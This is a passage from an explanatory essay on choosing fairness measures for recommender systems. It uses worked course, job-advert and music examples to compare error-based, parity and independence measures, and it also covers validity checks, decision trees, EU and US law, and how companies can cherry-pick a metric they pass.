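The harm may also be one that none of these formulas measures. Ekstrand and Pera point out that a recommender that doesn't work with screen readers fails visually impaired users, no matter how good its recommendations are.

For users, the choice among the error-based measures depends on the second question. Underestimation unfairness suits applications where missed recommendations do more harm than unwanted ones, overestimation unfairness suits those where unwanted recommendations do more harm, and value unfairness weights the two equally. Suppose a developer must choose between two models for a single course. Model A underestimates women's interest by 0.40 on average and overestimates men's by 0.10. Model B underestimates women's interest by 0.15 and overestimates men's by 0.40.

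| Measure | Model A | Model B | Fairer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.50 | 0.55 | A |
| Absolute | 0.30 | 0.25 | B |
| Underestimation | 0.40 | 0.15 | B |
| Overestimation | 0.10 | 0.40 | A |

If an underestimation gap does $w$ times as much harm as an overestimation gap of the same size, the total harm is $0.40w + 0.10$ for A and $0.15w + 0.40$ for B. B is better when $0.25w > 0.30$, that is, when $w > 1.2$, so the developer only needs to judge whether $w$ is above 1.2. A student who never hears of a suitable course may miss a career, while an unwanted suggestion takes a minute to read, so $w$ is probably well above 1.2 and B is the better model. For adverts for expensive loans, an unwanted recommendation could do more harm than a missed one, and A would be better.

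Absolute unfairness also favours B, but only because 0.15 and 0.40 happen to be closer together than 0.40 and 0.10.

None of the four measures shows which group is worse off. A model that underestimated men's interest by 0.40 and overestimated women's by 0.10 would have the same scores as model A. A developer who is mainly worried about unfairness to women has to look at each group's errors as well as the gap between them.

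### Respecting or correcting group differences

Error-based measures are suitable if the system should respect recorded differences in taste, but the developer needs a measure of parity or independence if the system should correct them. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, explain why experiments can't settle whether to respect or correct these differences. People disagree about measurement when they share an idea of fairness but prefer different formulas, and about values when their ideas of fairness differ. The paper calls for arguing about values openly, because mathematical language shuts out many of the people affected. Choosing between value and absolute unfairness is largely a matter of measurement, while choosing between value unfairness and parity is mostly about values.

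Researchers disagree about what non-parity is for. Smith lists it among the measures for users, under the goal that recommended items should not be related to a user's group. Amigó, Deldjoo and colleagues, in *A Unifying and General Account of Fairness Measurement in Recommender Systems*, list it among the measures of item exposure. Yao and Huang's formula compares groups of users, which supports Smith's classification. But as the nursing example showed, non-parity can be zero when women and men are recommended completely different jobs, so a value of zero doesn't ensure that Smith's goal is met.

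For independence, Amigó and colleagues suggest mutual information, which depends on what each group is shown:

$$I = \sum_{g,c} P(g,c)\,\ln\frac{P(g,c)}{P(g)\,P(c)}$$

Here $P(g,c)$ is the share of all recommendations that show items of category $c$ to group $g$, and $P(g)$ and $P(c)$ are the overall shares of the group and the category. Suppose women and men see equally many job adverts, and 20% of the women's adverts and 40% of the men's are for executive jobs. Then $I$ is 0.024. It would be 0 if both groups saw the same mix, and 0.69 if men saw only executive adverts and women saw only other adverts.

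A system can easily score zero, meaning perfect independence, without making useful recommendations. In a test on artificial data by Amigó and colleagues, a system that gave everyone the same list of popular items and one that ordered items at random were both perfectly independent. Recommendation quality therefore needs to be checked along with independence.

### Lists, ratings and group data

Yao and Huang's error-based measures apply directly when users see predicted ratings. When users see only a ranked list, an error matters only if it changes the order. For example, if every prediction for women is half a point too low, underestimation unfairness may be 0.5 even though each woman's list stays in the same order.

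A small error can remove a course from a list. Suppose a woman would rate a course 4.2, and a course needs a predicted rating of at least 4.0 to make her list. Model A's average error of −0.40 lowers the prediction to 3.8, which leaves the course out. Model B's average error of −0.15 lowers it to 4.05, which keeps the course in. If the cut-off were 3.7, both models would recommend it. For lists, comparing the share of suitable courses that fail to appear for each group measures the harm more closely. The gap in NDCG between groups is a broader alternative. These list-based scores change in jumps, so a developer may still have to train with a rating-based penalty and use a list-based score to judge the result. For exposure, Rampisela's guidelines help developers choose a measure that suits the available data.

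All of these comparisons require data on who belongs to which group. Without such data, a developer can measure the spread of quality across individuals, or limit the worst average loss that any sufficiently large set of users could have. Smith lists the second approach as "non-demographic fairness", but the worst-off users it protects may not be the group the developer had in mind. A developer can also estimate group membership, although estimates tend to make real gaps look smaller, as with LinkedIn's race estimates.

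### Courses, job adverts and music

The answers differ considerably between applications:

| Application | Costlier mistake | Recorded group differences | First measure | Also monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courses | Missing a suitable course | Respect, but look for past steering | Underestimation unfairness, or suitable courses missing from lists | Value unfairness, accuracy for each group |
| Job adverts | Never seeing a suitable job | Correct where discrimination shaped them | Independence of the kinds of job shown, among similarly qualified people | List quality for each group |
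| Music | Neither costs much | Respect | Gap in list quality | Artists' exposure |

The entry for job adverts is the most disputable. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) gives the example of women receiving lower-quality job recommendations than others, which is a failure of equity. Amigó and colleagues suggest that the mix of executive and low-qualified jobs might need to be independent of gender and age. These two aims conflict if the developer measures quality by past clicks. Women may have clicked on nursing adverts because an earlier system showed them little else, and a stereotyped list then scores well on quality. Comparing people with similar qualifications avoids showing executive jobs to people who can't get them, but qualifications may reflect past discrimination.

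In music recommendation, equalizing average predictions for women and men would serve no obvious purpose. Poor recommendations for one group are still worth finding, but a training penalty may be the wrong way to fix them. Ekstrand and Pera describe a service that performs badly for listeners in one region because it has poor information about their songs. Better song data would help those listeners without making anyone else's lists worse.

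### Does the number capture the harm?

A measure can seem to fit on all these questions and still miss the harm in practice. Construct validity is how well a number captures what it stands for. Jacobs and Wallach illustrate it with models that US hospitals use to choose patients for extra care. The models predicted the cost of each patient's future care as a proxy for need. Black patients had less access to care, so their care cost less than that of equally ill white patients. In one such model, only 18% of the patients selected were Black.

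Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven aspects of validity, which a developer can apply to underestimation unfairness in a course recommender. Face validity means only that the scores look plausible. Content validity means that the formula covers the whole harm. Underestimation unfairness falls well short of this on real data, because Yao and Huang's averages include only students who rated the course. They leave out women who never heard of it, although the measure is supposed to protect them. A university could partly correct this by asking a random sample of students about courses they haven't taken.

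A score has convergent validity if it agrees with established measures of the same thing, and discriminant validity if unrelated things don't affect it. Scores based on a few raters have poor discriminant validity because they rise with random noise.

Predictive validity requires a score to predict something outside its own formula. If underestimation matters, the courses with the largest gaps should attract fewer women than a survey of interests would suggest. Hypothesis validity means that the scores fit what researchers already believe about the harm. Non-parity has a problem here because, in Yao and Huang's simulations, making women who enjoy STEM rare seemed to leave it unchanged but worsened all the error-based scores.

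The last aspect, consequential validity, concerns what happens once people use the measure. Smith warns that a number can become a worse measure of the value it stands for when decisions depend on it, as test scores can when teachers teach to the test.

A fairness score also has to be reliable. Jacobs and Wallach describe an experienced New York teacher whose effectiveness score went from 6 out of 100 to 96 in a year. To check reliability, a developer can recalculate the fairness score on several random splits of the ratings. If the ranking of two models changes from split to split, the developer can't use the score to justify choosing one over the other.

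These checks also work for measures of rankings. *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020) uses the same seven aspects to assess a measure of how much search results convey gender stereotypes. Validity is a matter of degree, and no measure will do well on every aspect.

### Decision aids

The best-known guide to choosing a fairness measure is the "fairness tree" in *Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018), which was designed with policymakers. One of its main questions is whether the resulting action will help people or hurt them. The tree leads to measures of false negatives (people the model wrongly passes over) if the action helps, as housing assistance does, and to measures of false positives if it hurts, as a fine does.

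One of their cases shows both the use and the limits of the tree. A US city could offer preventive help to 150 of the roughly 400,000 people who had repeated contact with the criminal justice system. Because the action helps people, the tree recommends a measure based on those who were missed. Saleiro and colleagues compared the share of passed-over people who went on to reoffend, which was 5.6% for Black people and 3.5% for white people. By this measure, the model was unfair to Black people by a factor of 1.6. Yet Black people were about twice as likely as white people to be selected (0.055% against 0.028%), so the model was unfair to white people by a measure of selection.

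The first measure also reveals little about the model, because with only 150 places, the share of passed-over people who reoffend is almost the same as the group's overall rate of reoffending, whichever 150 people the model picks. Even if Black people had received all 150 places instead of about 50, and everyone selected would otherwise have reoffended, the 5.6% would have fallen by only about 0.1 percentage points. A decision tree can therefore lead to a measure that suits the purpose in principle but no model could improve much.

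Smith and Beattie also object to using this tree for recommenders because it requires engineers to know policy terms such as "punitive" and "assistive", and because its measures assume yes-or-no outcomes with a known right answer. A recommender produces a list, and nobody knows how much users would have liked the items they never saw. The question about help and harm is still useful because it closely resembles the one about missed and unwanted recommendations, but the formulas at the ends of the branches are harder to apply to recommenders.

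Smith therefore developed a draft tree for recommenders and tried it out with 15 practitioners at Spotify. The branches separate users from providers, groups from individuals, and, for providers, being left out of lists from being ranked low in them. Each path ends in a category of measures. The "group error" category includes value, absolute and underestimation unfairness but not overestimation unfairness. The tree does not separate the measures within a category, so it cannot be used to choose between models A and B.

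The trial also showed that clear questions don't always lead to suitable answers. Four participants found the choice between group and individual fairness especially easy, but picked an option that seemed to fit their own problem less well. Another took the most familiar path, partly because its wording matched business goals and would make it easier to persuade a product manager. Smith concluded that several measures can suit the same problem equally well, and that practitioners need help weighing the consequences more than a prescribed answer.

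The framework of Amigó and colleagues is more formal. A developer specifies the benefit, who receives it, how to divide people or items into groups, how the system displays items, and what counts as a fair distribution. These choices determine which of 18 measures to use. The last choice matters most, and the framework makes it explicit but leaves it to the developer. Suppose artists are divided into two groups, and one group makes 20% of the songs, accounts for 30% of what listeners like, and gets 30% of the exposure. That group gets too much exposure if exposure should follow the number of songs, too little if the two groups should get equal shares, and the right amount if exposure should follow listeners' tastes.

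### What the law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act requires most online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders in plain language. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version that doesn't rely on profiling, assess every year whether their systems threaten fundamental rights such as non-discrimination, and act on the risks they find. Independent auditors check their compliance, but the Act doesn't prescribe a fairness measure.

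Under the EU's AI Act, systems that target job adverts, filter job applications or assess creditworthiness are high-risk. So are systems that decide on admission to education or on the level of education a person can get. A music recommender is not high-risk, and an ordinary course recommender may not be either. Providers of high-risk systems must examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and document the metrics they used to test for discriminatory effects, but they choose these metrics themselves. Under strict safeguards, the Act lets them use sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, which can help with the fifth question. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers have moved to postpone them to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment.

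In the US, separate laws cover employment (Title VII of the Civil Rights Act), housing (the Fair Housing Act) and credit (the Equal Credit Opportunity Act). All three prohibit intentional discrimination. Title VII also prohibits disparate impact, meaning practices that disproportionately exclude a group without a business need, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act does too. The credit law's coverage of disparate impact is more contested, and the federal consumer credit regulator has moved to drop it from its rules. A presidential order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, but people can still sue under Title VII. It is often unclear how far these laws apply to a platform that distributes an advert, as opposed to the employer, landlord or lender behind it.

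As a rule of thumb, US employment guidelines from 1978 treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as a sign of disparate impact. Saleiro and colleagues use the same 80% as an example tolerance in their toolkit. If a system showed an executive job to 10% of qualified women and 14% of qualified men, the ratio would be 0.71, which is below the threshold. This is only an analogy, because seeing an advert is not the same as being selected for a job. Still, the rule is much closer to a measure of exposure or independence than to Yao and Huang's error-based measures, which have no direct counterpart in these laws. A job platform that reports only a low score for value unfairness, one of those error-based measures, has not shown that it would withstand a claim of disparate impact.

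The law can also restrict how a company corrects unfairness. Title VII forbids adjusting the scores of employment-related tests by race or sex. It is unclear whether this rule covers a recommender's scores, but a company that plans separate adjustments for women and men, like those LinkedIn tried for its profile recommendations, needs legal advice before using them in hiring.

### One measure or a combination

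Once a developer has ranked the harms, they can train the recommender to optimise the most important measure and monitor the others, or they can put several measures into the objective. Yao and Huang suggest both options in their conclusion.

A single objective is easier to explain and check. The measures that are only monitored also remain more trustworthy, because optimizing a measure can exploit its weaknesses. But the harm can move elsewhere, as seems to have happened when Fang and colleagues targeted overestimation and the implied underestimation rose slightly. Monitoring helps only if someone has decided beforehand how large a rise would block a launch.

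A combination guards against such shifts during training, but its weights can reflect a decision that nobody consciously made. Equal weights on overestimation and underestimation ($w = 1$) favour model A, which is probably the wrong choice for a course recommender. Setting $w = 2$ favours B, with a total of 0.70 against 0.90 for A. A developer who has considered how harmful each kind of error is can therefore express the answer to the second question as a single objective, a weighted sum of these two measures.

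Combining value unfairness with parity is harder to justify. The two goals conflict wherever the groups' recorded tastes differ, and the weight determines how much of that difference the system removes. Choosing the weight therefore means answering the third question, and a developer who hasn't answered it shouldn't rely on a default. When goals conflict like this, it is clearer to optimize one main objective and set explicit limits on the other measures.

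It is uncertain how tight the limits should be. One fairness expert whom Smith interviewed suggested using the smallest difference that people would notice. Users might not notice a change from 0.05 to 0.08 on some measure, for example, but would notice one from 0.05 to 0.25. This is a sensible way to avoid chasing tiny gains, but it is a weak test of harm because people can miss unfairness that affects them. For instance, a woman who is never shown a job advert may not know that she missed it, and another expert pointed out that many forms of unfairness show up only across a whole group.

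### Picking the measure one passes

The freedom to choose a measure of unfairness can also be abused. Suppose a company promises that its unfairness score will not exceed 0.30. Model A passes on absolute and overestimation unfairness, and model B passes on absolute and underestimation unfairness. The company can launch either one and publish a score that meets the limit. It can also choose which groups to compare, which items to include and where to set the limit, which gives it many more chances to find a test it passes.

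A company has much less freedom to pick a fairness measure that makes its product look good if it writes down the measure, the groups, the limit and the reasons before anyone sees the scores. This works less well for an existing product, because staff may already know from earlier versions which measures look good. A fixed plan can also lock in a bad measure, so the company needs to be able to change it, provided it publishes the reason for the change and the results on both the old and new measures.

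Another safeguard is to report several measures. Underestimation and overestimation unfairness are more informative together than either is alone, because their sum gives value unfairness and their difference sets a minimum for absolute unfairness. Publishing each group's average signed error on each item would be better still, because outsiders could then calculate all four error-based measures and see which group is worse off. To protect raters' privacy, the company would have to leave out items with very few raters, which may exclude the items where a small group fares worst. Even with everything reported, the company would still have to choose which measure to use when deciding whether to launch.

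Saleiro and colleagues propose that data scientists audit a model while building it, and that the policymakers who will use it repeat the audit before accepting it and at intervals afterwards. A company that sells to the public has no such customer, so a regulator, an outside auditor or a users' group would have to repeat the audit. New York City has had a similar rule for automated hiring tools since 2023. Employers who use them must have an independent auditor compare selection or scoring rates by sex and race, and must publish a summary. The city sets the formula, so employers can't choose a favourable one, but it sets no pass mark. The rule also covers only people who have applied for a job, so the audit would miss unfairness in who sees the advert.

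The people affected can also help to choose the measure. They know about harms that a developer may overlook, and they have less reason to prefer a measure on which the company does well. But they have their own interests, and one of Smith's experts expected providers to complain about their exposure even when they knew it was what they deserved, in the hope of getting more. Users also rarely see other people's lists, so they can't easily judge a gap between groups. The people affected are therefore better placed to answer the first three questions, on who is harmed, which mistakes do more harm and which differences to correct, than to choose between formulas. If they answer those questions before the company tests its models, the company will find it much harder to choose a measure just because its models pass.
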